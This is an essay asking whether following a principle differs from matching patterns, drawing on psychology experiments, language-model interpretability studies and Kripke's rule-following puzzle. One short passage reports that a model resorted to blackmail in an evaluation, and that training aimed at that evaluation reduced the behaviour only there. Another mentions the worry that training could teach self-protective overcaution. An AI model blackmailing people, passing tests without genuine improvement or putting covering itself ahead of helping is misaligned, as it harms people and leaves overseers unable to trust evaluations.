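# Is There a Real Difference Between Following a Principle and Matching Patterns?

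## What following a principle and matching patterns are taken to mean

Following a principle and matching patterns are two descriptions of how a mind or a machine uses past cases to judge a new one. Someone who follows a principle grasps a general consideration and works out what it implies for the new case, while someone who matches patterns judges the case by its resemblance to patterns stored or learned earlier. Psychologists have argued for decades over which description fits human thought, with some proposing that people apply mental rules and others that they compare new cases with remembered ones.

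The contrast now comes up most often in arguments about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually as a criticism. When a model solves one problem but fails another with the same structure, critics conclude that it was only matching patterns. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) compares such a model to a student who has seen many worked solutions and can solve a new problem as long as it has the same format. Højer (2025) makes a more technical case in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, arguing that apparent reasoning in these systems reflects statistical regularities in their training text, with no guarantee of logical consistency.

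The charge of mere pattern matching assumes that people do something else, and Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) test that assumption in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. One reply rejects the charge outright, arguing that the contrast is misleading because people are themselves completing abstract patterns when they apply a rule. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take a similar position in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, calling pattern matching a key ingredient of real intelligence.

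The distinction between following a principle and matching patterns depends largely on how abstract a pattern may be. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas borrow from the linguist Adele Goldberg the idea that a language is a large stock of patterns. Some are fixed, like "kick the bucket". Some have a gap, like "to jog ___ memory". Others are frames with no fixed words, such as subject-verb-object-object, which fits "Lisa bought Mary a book" and many other sentences. Language models can use such frames. When the researchers replaced most of the content words in an unpublished story with nonsense, a model rendered "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original had "a second chair". A frame like this could be called either a pattern or a rule. The literature rarely settles which, and Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional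 Task Structures*, complain that the lack of a precise definition leaves it unclear which behaviours should count as pattern matching.

### A library rule and three learners

Suppose a library adopts the rule "no food in the library" to keep stains and pests off the books. A rule here means a general instruction or standard that sorts cases, such as which items may be brought in. This rule is based on a principle, roughly that things which stain paper or feed vermin should be kept away from books. A principle explains and justifies a set of verdicts, and anyone who holds it can draw new verdicts from it. The rule's text is what its words literally say, and its purpose is what the library adopted it to achieve.

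Three learners spend a year beside the librarian at the door. They watch the librarian refuse sandwiches, crisps, apples and slices of cake, and wave through notebooks, umbrellas, laptops and pencils. At the end of the year the librarian quizzes them on every case they saw, and all three get full marks. They got there differently:

- The list-keeper wrote down each case with its verdict.
- The look-matcher acquired a reaction to anything that looks like food.
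- The purpose-tracker found out what the rule is for, and asks of each item whether it could stain the books or attract pests.

Then a visitor arrives with a wax apple for a drawing class. The look-matcher refuses it because it looks just like the apples the librarian turned away. The purpose-tracker admits it because cold wax leaves no juice on a page and gives pests very little to eat. The list-keeper can't decide, because the wax apple isn't on the list. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, call this sort of system a "memory bank", which does not generalize to new items at all. To decide, the list-keeper needs something extra, such as a default ("admit whatever isn't listed") or a habit of copying the verdict on the nearest listed case. That habit requires a measure of nearness, and if nearness means similar looks, the list-keeper has more or less become the look-matcher.

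The next item is a sandwich sealed in airtight glass for an exhibition. The look-matcher refuses it. The purpose-tracker admits it because the glass contains the crumbs and keeps out ants. Whether the list-keeper treats it as a new case depends on how the list describes sandwiches. The entry "sandwich: refuse" covers it, but "unwrapped sandwich in a student's hand: refuse" does not, so even simply storing cases requires deciding which details to include.

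The last item is an open pot of sugary paint. The look-matcher lets it in because it doesn't look like food, but the purpose-tracker stops it because it could ruin a shelf of books and attract ants.

| Item | List-keeper | Look-matcher | Purpose-tracker | The rule's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wax apple | no entry | refuse | admit | admit |
| Sandwich in a sealed case | depends on how the entry reads | refuse | admit | refuse |
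| Open pot of sugary paint | no entry | admit | refuse | admit |

After a year of perfect agreement, the look-matcher and the purpose-tracker disagree about all three items. A fourth learner who went strictly by the word "food" would agree with the purpose-tracker about the apple but not about the sandwich or the paint. So we can't simply say that the purpose-tracker follows the *rule* best. A librarian who wants to avoid arguments at the door might prefer the literal reader, and experimenters have built tests around this kind of conflict between text and purpose.

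In ordinary speech, the purpose-tracker follows a principle and the look-matcher matches patterns. Someone who accepts the reply about abstract patterns would say that the purpose-tracker also matches a stored pattern, "something messy or edible within reach of books", and both descriptions fit the same three verdicts.

### Surface features and functional differences

People who say that a system merely matches patterns often add that it reacts to surface features. A surface feature is a property of a case that can change without changing the rule's verdict, such as the kind of bread in the sandwich or the colour of the wrapper. Whether a property counts as a surface feature can depend on whether we judge the case by the rule's text or by its purpose. The glass around the exhibited sandwich is a surface feature relative to the text of the library rule, because a sandwich under glass is still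 food, but it is the most important feature of the case relative to the rule's purpose.

For language models, Højer offers a way to measure sensitivity to changes that ought not to matter. A model takes a stretch of text *x* and returns a probability for each possible continuation. Write that whole distribution as κ(· | *x*), and let *t* be any change to the text that preserves its logic. The model is approximately invariant under such changes if, for every *t*,

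V( κ(· | *x*), κ(· | *t*(*x*)) ) ≤ ε

Here V is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of continuations. If ε is zero, the change makes no difference. For example, a model that must answer "admit" or "refuse" might give "refuse" a probability of 0.95 for a sandwich in white paper and 0.70 for the same sandwich in brown paper. The distance is 0.25, which is large when only the colour of the paper has changed. Real models show sensitivities of this general kind. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) cites findings that minor formatting changes can shift accuracy drastically while the meaning stays the same.

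A functional difference is a difference in what systems do across possible inputs, whatever they are made of. The look-matcher and the purpose-tracker did the same thing on every actual input for a year, but they were functionally different the whole time because they would have responded differently to a wax apple. A person and a machine that would give the same verdict on every possible item have no functional difference, even if nothing inside them is alike.

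The same observed behaviour can have different causes. *Understanding "Rules"* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) describes two drivers who stop at a red light. One knows the traffic regulations and stops because of them. The other does not know them and stops because the pretty colour is intriguing. Only the first driver is following the rule, while the second driver's behaviour merely accords with it. An observer could not tell them apart by watching only traffic lights, but seeing one of them brake for a red shop sign would be a clue. It is harder to say whether every difference of this kind must show up in behaviour, given enough odd situations.

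### Three questions inside one

Asking whether the contrast between principles and patterns is coherent combines several questions. In the subtitle of *Similarity and rules*, Hahn and Chater separated three about rule-based and similarity-based thinking: whether the two are distinct, whether they are exhaustive and whether they are empirically distinguishable. The same questions apply to principles and patterns.

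Distinctness concerns whether following a principle and matching patterns are two different things. If "pattern" covers only how items look, the look-matcher and the purpose-tracker clearly do different things. If a pattern can be as abstract as we like, the library's principle is itself a pattern, and following it is one way of matching. Anyone defending the contrast therefore has to say how abstract a pattern can be, while anyone rejecting it has to say what "pattern" still excludes. Calling something pattern matching is uninformative if the term covers every possible way of reaching a verdict.

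Even if the two are distinct, they may not cover all cases. The list-keeper with no default and no sense of nearness neither follows a principle nor extends a pattern. A fourth kind of learner might go by looks on busy days and think about the purpose only when something odd turns up, as many real door attendants probably do. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) argues for a spectrum in language models. Depending on how much of a certain structure the training data contain, a model can carry out a precise sequence of steps on a well-structured task and fall back on statistical pattern recognition where the next step is ambiguous. Step-by-step reasoning is not quite the same as following a principle, since one can reason in steps from a bad list, but the idea of a scale with mixtures along it applies to both.

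The remaining question is what evidence can show how a learner reaches its answers. Three well-chosen items separated the three learners in an afternoon, which the year of past cases could not do, but the items worked because the candidates were known beforehand. An unknown learner at the door who answers correctly about the paint may be tracking the purpose, or may once have seen the librarian turn away a pot of paint. Further tests can rule out some explanations but might never leave just one, so an investigator may also have to look at how the learner was taught, how it copes with correction, or what goes on inside it.

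Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Two processes could be distinct and still produce the same judgments in every case anyone ever tests. They could also be easy to tell apart in clear cases even though most real minds fall somewhere between them.

### What it means to say that a trained model has internalized a norm

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, billions of them in many current systems. Its input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program works through an enormous body of text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that actually followed, and shifts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave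 to the actual token. The error is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. As Højer stresses, this objective includes no rules or logic. Still, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas cite 1990 work by Jeff Elman showing that a network learns categories like noun and verb by predicting the next word.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers may supply good answers for the model to imitate. They may also have the model produce several answers, score or rank them, and adjust the model to make the better ones more likely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, works from a long document about the conduct it wants. Anthropic says that Claude models generate training material based on this document, including conversations where it might be relevant, responses in line with the document's values, and rankings of possible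 responses.

So a model is taught a norm partly through an explanation and partly through many cases, much as the three learners were taught the library rule. This training changes the model's numbers but adds no line that a developer could read as "no food in the library".

Developers nonetheless use this contrast to describe their aims. Anthropic wants its models "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, want Claude to avoid clearly unethical actions "because it has internalized good values", and not merely because the company approves of avoiding them. They still keep a few hard constraints because, they write, clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. But they worry that a model trained to recommend professional help whenever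 emotional topics come up, even where this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about helping the person. They foresee this risk but did not measure it. As in the library problem, the same training cases fit more than one lesson.

The claim that a model has internalized a norm covers cases outside its training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the library rule and tests it on a thousand new sandwiches and notebooks. A perfect score would not show that the model had internalized the rule, because the look-matcher would get one too.

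*Teaching Claude why* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a real case of this. Training on prompts very similar to those in one evaluation sharply reduced how often the model resorted to blackmail in that evaluation, but did not improve its results on a held-out assessment, a set of tests that the developers had kept out of the training. Anthropic called such training risky because it weakens developers' ability to detect misaligned behaviour without substantially reducing that behaviour in general.

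The opposite mistake also does harm. Someone who believes that a model merely matches patterns will expect it to let the sugary paint through, and may therefore restrict it or discount its answers. If its patterns are abstract enough for it to stop the paint, that person has rejected a model that would have made a good door attendant because of a label.

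## Evidence that people apply rules by completing patterns

The reply to the charge of mere pattern matching starts with what people do when they apply a rule. Its defenders don't lay it out in steps, but their reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. To apply a rule, a person has to recognize whether the case at hand falls under it.
2. Recognizing a case is a kind of pattern completion. Part of a familiar configuration is present, and the mind fills in the rest, including the verdict.
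3. So people apply rules by completing patterns.
4. Something that people and machines both do cannot set machines apart from people.
5. So calling a machine a "mere pattern matcher" does not set it apart from people.

It's hard to deny that applying a rule takes recognition. A librarian who enforces "no food in the library" could write a second rule defining food, but somebody would have to apply the words of that rule too. At some point the librarian has to recognize, without another rule, that the visitor is holding a sandwich. *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application* (Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos, 2002) makes the related point that there are good theoretical reasons to doubt that people apply an explicit rule by checking its stated features one by one, regardless of context.

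The claim that recognition is pattern completion is more contentious. Howard Margolis defended it in his 1990 book *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition*, which describes cognition as "built out of sequences of patterned responses to cues". Studdiford and Lupyan take up this view and predict that, if the whole situation cues the response, details irrelevant to a problem's logic should still change people's answers, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

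Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas address the same claim by giving language models more of their nonsense-word tests. They scrambled a sports post on the day it appeared, so that no model could have trained on it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned it back into a story about a player with 88 receptions and a one-year deal for $12 million, though it named the wrong teams. They also scrambled a post asking whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 model read it as a question about MSG from a Chinese grocery. When the researchers put back one word, "Netherlands", the model instead produced a question about Dutch smoked beef, which is very close to the original.

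They argue that people do something similar when they use neighbouring words to read a blurred one. The demonstrations show that completing patterns can achieve far more than the word "mere" suggests. But they are only a handful of illustrations, and people seem much worse than the models at this task. The claim that people also *apply rules* this way needs separate evidence, most of which comes from experiments where people know the rule but still get the case wrong.

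### When people know the rule and still get it wrong

The best-known example is a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true? The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Only about one person in ten answers correctly. Many choose A and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

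Now suppose the rule is "anyone drinking beer must be over 18", and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. Most people correctly check the beer and 16 cards. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that accuracy changes with a problem's subject matter even though its logical form stays the same. Subject matter also affects how people judge arguments. Many people accept "All birds lay eggs; robins lay eggs; so robins are birds" and notice the flaw only when they replace "robins" with "crocodiles".

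A pattern account predicts content effects, since people can recognize from experience who is breaking a rule about under-age drinking, but have no such experience with a row of letters. However, the two versions of the card puzzle differ in more than familiarity. The beer rule sets out how people should behave, and participants look for who is breaking it, while the vowel rule describes the cards and may be false. Some psychologists therefore deny that the versions pose the same problem.

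Allen and Brooks (1991) tested rule use more directly by giving people a perfect rule and checking whether old examples interfered with it. The work grew out of Allen's 1990 thesis, *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*. Noelle describes the design in *On the Normativity of Failing to Recall Valid Advice* (2001). People sorted cartoon animals into "builders" and "diggers" using a rule they were told in advance, for example that an animal is a builder if it has at least two of three features (an angular body, spots and long legs). The participants practised on eight animals, five times each, and then saw eight new ones.

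Each new animal had a partner among the practice animals that differed from it only in its spots. For example, a practice animal with an angular body, spots and short legs has two of the three features, so it is a builder. The same animal without spots has only one, so it is a digger, though it looks almost the same. People classified about 80% of the new animals correctly when the partner belonged to the same category, but only around 55% when it belonged to the other one, where guessing would have given 50%. Their correct answers were also slower when the partner belonged to the other category.

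That is a large effect, but some of it may come from the choice of animals. Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, pointed out two problems. The clearest animals, those with all three builder features or none, always had a partner in the same category, which made that group easier. Spots also came last in the rule, so someone who checked the features in order could classify every animal in the easy group after two checks but needed a third for every animal in the hard group. Thibaut and Gelaes repeated a later version of the experiment with 24 students, who had the rule on a sheet in front of them throughout. When they controlled for both problems, the effect disappeared. It came back in a second experiment where the new animals looked more like their practice partners. So old examples can disturb the use of a rule, but it seems the new item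 has to look very similar to one of them.

Another difficulty is that applying a "two out of three" rule amounts to counting how far an animal resembles an ideal builder, so someone who goes by resemblance isn't obviously departing from the rule. Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, removed this difficulty by using simple, perfectly predictive rules and new items that resembled the old ones only in features the rule ignored. Attending to the resemblance could only hurt performance, but it still affected both errors and reaction times. They concluded that people cannot switch the effect off. In one of these experiments, with rules as simple as "has a triangle", the effect was also small, around 5%, compared with 20 to 40% or more in the experiments with animals. People with an easy rule mostly follow it, but their memories of examples sometimes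 interfere.

Why would anyone consult an old example while holding a perfect rule? Noelle considers the possibility that this is sensible. Teachers' rules are often approximate or have exceptions, and things that look alike usually do belong together. To test the idea, Noelle used a model of ideal memory by the psychologist John Anderson, which retrieves whichever memory is most likely to be useful now:

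P(A | H, Q) = P(A | H) × ∏ P(i | A) / P(i)

Here A is the event that a given memory is needed, H is the history of its past use, and Q is the present situation, made up of features *i*. The first factor favours memories that have been useful often and recently. The product favours memories associated with what is now in view, which should help memories of the old animals more than the rule, because a rule in words has no body shape or spots. Yet in the basic simulation the rule scored highest throughout, and the model followed it perfectly. The model made mistakes like people's only after Noelle added a rehearsal mechanism. So an efficient memory can produce the interference but does not always do so.

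None of these rules was familiar before the experiment. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (Lupyan, 2013) tested rules that educated adults have known since school. Some people classified 798 as odd, and some said that scalene triangles, which have three unequal sides, were not triangles. People made these errors with and without time pressure, including people who could state the rule in full. According to *Even or odd* (2013), a report from Lupyan's university, UW-Madison, the participants knew that only the last digit decides whether a number is even.

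A sizeable minority also thought that 400 is "more even" than 798. The rule doesn't allow degrees of evenness, but the answer makes sense if people compare numbers with a typical even number, since 798 has two odd digits. The blog Minding the Brain (2013) reports that people similarly judged older women with more grandchildren to be more grandmotherly, though one grandchild is enough to make a woman a grandmother. Lupyan concludes that human procedures only approximate rules and "never fully abstract from the specifics of the input". "Never" is a strong word for errors that only some people made. Still, it's hard to explain why anyone would call 798 odd unless the 7 and the 9 influenced the answer.

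### The same everyday questions for people and models

If people and language models both complete patterns, they might be misled by the same details. Studdiford and Lupyan tested this with 433 short prompts about everyday events, each with a blank and two possible completions. In one, a painting is north of someone called Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. It is still north, because turning around doesn't move Ali or the painting. The prompts covered changes in location, changes in state, and directions relative to a person or to the compass. In some, the blank was the outcome of an event, and in others it was the cause.

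The researchers recruited 162 people online and excluded 20 who failed attention checks or answered too fast. The remaining 142 answered 55 prompts each, so each prompt received about 18 answers. In 71% of their answers, participants chose the option that the researchers counted as correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers gave the same prompts to 46 language models, 42 of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and inspect them.

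People and models tended to find the same types of prompt hard. Across prompt types, the accuracy of Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. Both people and models did better when the thing to the north was a distant city than when it was a nearby object such as a painting. The researchers suggest that "Chicago" calls up a map with fixed compass directions, while "painting" calls up a room, where people think of front and back.

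Another set of prompts changed only one noun at a time. When told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people said that the coffee gets colder. When "coffee" was replaced with "stew", fewer than 1% said that the stew gets colder. The researchers reasoned that the noun should make no difference, because in both cases the item is on the table, not on the stove.

To check that people weren't just guessing, the researchers tested a second group, reported as 70 people in one place and 49 in another. They repeated the questions each person had missed and asked for written justifications. A mistake the first time raised the likelihood of a mistake the second time by a factor of 3.84. It isn't clear how the researchers calculated that factor, because it requires a comparison with questions people got right the first time, and they describe repeating only the missed ones.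 Still, some people defended their wrong answers in writing, which counts against pure guessing.

#### Are the "correct" answers correct?

Not all of them. The appendix shows a selection of prompts with the answers that counted as correct, and a few are plainly wrong:

- A painting is to Ali's left and somebody moves it left. The answer key has it ending up on Ali's right. The 70% of people who disagreed count as mistaken.
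- Ali is holding a tennis ball, and a ping-pong ball is on the floor. What does Ali do to bring the ping-pong ball closer to the tennis ball? The key has "drops", while 80% of people chose "picks up".
- Mark starts north of Milwaukee and ends up northeast of it. The key has him going west.

Others are debatable. In one, Ali bumps a wine glass, the wine spills on the floor, and the question is whether the glass was on the floor or on the table. The answer key gives "the floor", but wine glasses usually stand on tables, and wine spilled from a table can easily reach the floor.

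These errors in the answer key also distort the comparison with models. On the ping-pong prompt, the larger Gemma 3 27B model agreed with most people, and both were marked wrong for the correct answer. On the painting prompt, the same model slightly favored the key's answer, which most people rightly rejected, and was marked right. The appendix shows only prompts with especially high or low scores, so we can't tell from it how many keys are wrong or how far the true human average is from 71%.

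The stew prompt has a different weakness. "Colder" is right if the stew is hot and stays where it is. But readers normally assume that a story includes a detail for a reason, so they may take the mention of turning on the stove to mean that the stew is about to go on it. That assumption is more natural for stew than for a served cup of coffee. A result below 1% is much worse than guessing, which suggests that nearly everyone understood the prompt the same way and answered a slightly different question from the one the researchers intended. A defender can fairly reply that inferring an unstated plan from the word "stew" is pattern completion. Even so, people would be understanding the story in a reasonable way, which is hardly a failure to apply what they know about heat.

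The compass prompts are the best evidence in the study that people answer from a familiar pattern (turning around reverses things) and fail to apply a principle they would surely accept if someone stated it. If a box is east of Ali and Ali turns around, the box is still east of Ali, and no charitable reading puts it to the west. Only 36% of people got this right.

### Looking inside the models

Similar errors can have different causes. Studdiford and Lupyan could not directly examine the internal processing of their human participants, so they examined the models' attention heads. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with many heads. At each position in the text, a head gathers information from earlier words and passes it on to later layers.

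The researchers wanted to know which heads respond to the relation in a prompt and which respond to its particular content. Take the prompt about the painting north of Ali. Replacing "painting" with "mountain" changes the content but not the right answer, while replacing "north" with "south" changes the relation and the right answer with it. They ran the model on a changed prompt, copied the output of a single head, and put it in place of that head's output while the model worked on the original prompt. Then they measured how much the model's preference moved:

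Δ = LD(original) − LD(original with the swapped head)

LD is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the incorrect one. A head is content-sensitive if swapping in the "mountain" output changes LD a lot and swapping in the "south" output changes it little, and abstraction-sensitive if the reverse is true. The researchers averaged the effects over many prompts and ranked the heads by the difference between the two effects.

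They then removed heads by setting their output to zero. Removing even a few of the most content-sensitive heads from Gemma 4 12B quickly made its answers less like people's. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance less than removing heads at random. The same held on average across 15 models. The models therefore represent abstract relations, but these representations aren't what makes them answer like people.

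This is better evidence than the match in behaviour alone, but it has limits. Content-sensitive heads tend to sit in earlier layers, which later layers depend on, and removing them hurt the models' accuracy more. Some of the lost resemblance may therefore come from general damage. For prompts that differ only in a noun, such as coffee and stew, the result is close to guaranteed, because a head that ignores the noun can't contribute to predicting differences the noun causes. Extending the result from models to people by analogy also assumes that similar errors have similar causes, which is part of what the study set out to show.

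The most accurate models resembled people less than weaker models did, which further complicates the analogy. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human participants, while Gemma 4 12B, the best match to people, scored only 61%. So a model can stop making the mistakes people make, and the content-driven answering that explains the resemblance may not explain the high scores. Studdiford and Lupyan say they could not inspect the stronger models, but they guess that training taught these models to pick abstractions that suit the task, without making them more abstract overall. DeepSeek-R1 did still resemble people in that it wrote longer chains of reasoning on the prompts that people found harder.

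### Whether the conclusion follows

Taken at face value, the human evidence shows that people who know a rule still make mistakes that depend on irrelevant details. A critic can answer that these mistakes reflect performance (what people do on a given occasion, with limited time, memory and attention) and not a lack of competence (what they are able to do in principle). The experiment offers some support for this. Only 31% of people said that soup on the table gets colder when Ali turns on the stove. But when the prompt said that the soup got colder and asked whether it had been on the table or the stove, 95% chose the table. People evidently know how soup and stoves work, but the second question brings out that knowledge better than the first.

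Studdiford and Lupyan reply that lapses would be scattered, whereas these errors recur in the same people and follow a pattern that language models can predict. This rules out momentary inattention but not a permanent limit on performance, which would also produce very regular errors. Nearly everyone stumbles repeatedly over "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", but with a pencil they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse and the mouse escaped.

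If the competence defence is right that people can know a principle and still fail some versions of a problem, then a model's failure on some versions doesn't show that it lacks the principle. Critics who excuse human errors as failures of performance, but treat the same errors in machines as proof of mere pattern matching, need an independent reason for the difference.

One possible difference is that people can check their first answer against the rule. Someone who has just called 798 odd can look at the last digit, recall the rule and withdraw the answer, and Studdiford and Lupyan agree that people can catch such errors about the painting too. A person who accepts the correction is treating the rule as the standard and the first reaction as a mistake. But people don't always correct themselves. When Lupyan asked people why they had left out scalene triangles, some insisted that those weren't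 really triangles.

To explain why stepping back sometimes works, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas propose that people manage strict logic by extending their pattern-matching minds with tools such as numerals, mathematical notation, diagrams and language itself, which let them handle larger and more abstract patterns. In long division on paper, for example, each step is a small familiar pattern and the layout records the rest. This accounts for much of mathematics, but less obviously for someone who corrects the 798 mistake with no tool except a sentence remembered from school. Lupyan seems to have recognized this difficulty in remarks that appear in Medical Xpress' *Understanding the difference between 'human smart' and 'computer smart'* (2013), which note that some people excel at following simple rules and that the real question is how people ever get past limits that appear to be built into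 neurons.

Other psychologists, including Ashby and Casale, argue that experiments have separated rule-based from similarity-based category learning in ways that point to distinct systems. People also differ in which they favour. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (2025) describes a task in which people learn made-up words, where those ending in "k" are animals and those ending in "t" are plants. After learning that "lonsink" is an animal, they see "lonsint". Someone who goes by the ending calls it a plant, while someone who goes by its resemblance to "lonsink" tends to call it an animal. If these differences last, "people complete patterns" describes some learners much better than others.

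A defender could call "ends in t" a more abstract pattern, but the term would then cover every procedure, even the one in a pocket calculator. No experiment could count against the claim that people apply rules by completing patterns. The evidence about builders, stew and 798 would be irrelevant, because perfect rule following would have supported the claim equally well.

Studdiford and Lupyan avoid this by using a narrower meaning. They call a system pattern-matching if its answers depend on the whole content of a case, so that changing an irrelevant detail can change the answer. Whether a system fits this description can be tested, and people often do. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also need the narrower meaning when they contrast brains with calculators, because a calculator that can add 3 and 5 can also add 5 and 3, and the same is true for any other pair of numbers.

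With the narrow meaning, the argument succeeds against one common version of the charge. Sensitivity to irrelevant details cannot by itself set a model apart from people, because people are sensitive to them too. But even with this meaning, there is still a real difference between answering from the whole content of a case and answering only from the features that a rule makes relevant. The person who calls "lonsint" a plant and the one who calls it an animal differ in this way, and two machines could too.

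## Why past cases alone do not fix which rule is being followed

Someone who calls "lonsint" a plant seems to be following the rule that words ending in "t" are plants. But if no word so far has had more than eight letters, all of that person's answers also fit the rule that words ending in "t" are plants if they have fewer than twelve letters and animals otherwise. So what makes the first rule, rather than the second, the one this person is following?

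Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Most later discussion starts from Saul Kripke's reading of it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Anyone who makes the charge of mere pattern matching assumes that there is a fact about whether somebody is following a given rule. If past answers don't settle that for a person, they don't settle it for a machine either.

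### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. (If you have, pick a larger number, since there is always one you haven't reached.) You work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum you have ever done has the same answer under both functions. The sceptic says that if you want to go on using "plus" as you always have, you should answer 5.

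Any other number would work as well as 5. For any finite record of sums and any number *c*, there is a function that agrees with addition on every pair in the record and equals *c* on every other pair. So whatever answer you give to a new sum, some function gives that answer and also fits every sum you have already done. More examples rule out some of these functions but always leave infinitely many. The library learners' year at the door leaves the rule open in the same way, because it fits both "no food" and "no food this year, and no umbrellas from January".

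Kripke's sceptic can raise the same doubt if you learned a method for adding and not a list of sums, because the instructions for the method consist of words you have used only finitely often. Suppose you learned to count one heap, count another, and then count the two together. Perhaps by "count" you meant "quount", which is to count normally unless the heap was made by combining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more things in it, and in that case to say 5.

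The sceptic grants you perfect recall and access to every relevant fact about your mind and behaviour, then asks which of those facts makes it true that you meant addition (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022). Kripke calls the quus suggestion "absolutely wild", but it is logically possible, so something ought to refute it. That refutation has to show that you meant addition rather than quaddition. Kripke thinks it also has to show why 125 is the answer you *should* give, and not just the one you feel like giving.

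### Dispositions

Which rule you were following might depend on what you would have said if asked. The look-matcher and the purpose-tracker differed all year because they would have treated a wax apple differently. Similarly, if you would have answered 125 all along when asked for 68 + 57, you were never quussing. This answers the sceptic's original example, but the sceptic can choose a different one.

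Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. You have no disposition to give their sum, so the sceptic can define a new version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers. The philosopher Simon Blackburn answered that ordinary things also have dispositions they will never show. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although we could never get it there. By the same reasoning, you are disposed to give the right sum for numbers you will never reach. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could break on Alpha Centauri while remaining the same glass, whereas you would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the enormous numbers. You could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that doesn't mean you have the potential to become world champion as you are now.

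Mistakes raise a more practical problem. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if Smith's dispositions to answer determine which function Smith means, then Smith means addition-without-carrying, and 28 is correct. Jared Warren tries to avoid this by counting only answers given in normal conditions, when the person is clear-headed, and by requiring that the share of wrong answers shrink towards zero as the person does more sums. Critics reply that someone who meant a quus-like function but kept giving the sum by mistake would have the same disposition. To exclude that person, Warren would have to include "means addition" in the description of normal conditions, which assumes what the theory is meant to explain.

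Dispositions are still useful for comparing learners. If two systems would answer differently on a sum that we can actually set them, they differ functionally, regardless of the sceptic's argument about numbers nobody will reach. The problem about mistakes is harder to set aside, because anyone testing a person or a model has to distinguish misapplying a rule from following a different one.

### Simplicity and naturalness

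Most people's first reaction is that quus is a silly function and addition is a sensible one, and David Lewis agreed. In a 1983 paper, he argued that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding is "worse by a disjunction" because it does one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. On his view, when your use of a word fits several meanings, you mean the most natural one. James Shaw has more recently defended a similar answer using everyday ideas of regularity, without Lewis's metaphysics.

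Which function looks simple can depend on the vocabulary we start from. Nelson Goodman's example was "grue", which applies to things that are green before some future date and blue afterwards. We find "grue" more complicated than "green", but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue first, then green) would have to explain "green" as grue before the date and bleen afterwards. Lewis holds that some properties really are more natural than others, whatever anyone's vocabulary, and uses this to choose between the candidates. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both colours and mathematical functions, because for colours it concerns similarity between things, and for functions it would have to mean something else.

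Another objection to the theory that the simplest hypothesis settles which rule you follow is that you seem to know what you mean by "plus" without reviewing your past sums and inferring that hypothesis. This is a good objection if the theory is meant to explain how you know what you mean. It has less force if the theory is only about which rule an observer should ascribe to you, which is the question in an experiment. A researcher who watches a child add and rejects quus as absurdly complicated is treating rival hypotheses as scientists usually do. But the researcher still needs a reason to think that the child, or the network, extends examples in the way the researcher finds simple.

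### A community that corrects mistakes

The answer Kripke draws from Wittgenstein doesn't rely on a fact about the individual. We say that Jones means addition when Jones's answers agree with ours often enough, particularly on easy sums, and when the wrong ones look like slips in a procedure we share. Answering 28 to 19 + 19 looks like forgetting to carry, but answering 5 to 68 + 57 doesn't look like any mistake we know. Talking this way helps us decide, for example, which grocers we can trust to count out five apples.

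But "say that Jones means addition only when Jones agrees with us" is itself a rule. If no fact determines which rule anyone follows, no fact determines whether we are following that one. Adding more people doesn't help, because a community has also done only finitely many sums. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* summarizes the sceptical argument as concluding that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life fixes what the speaker means.

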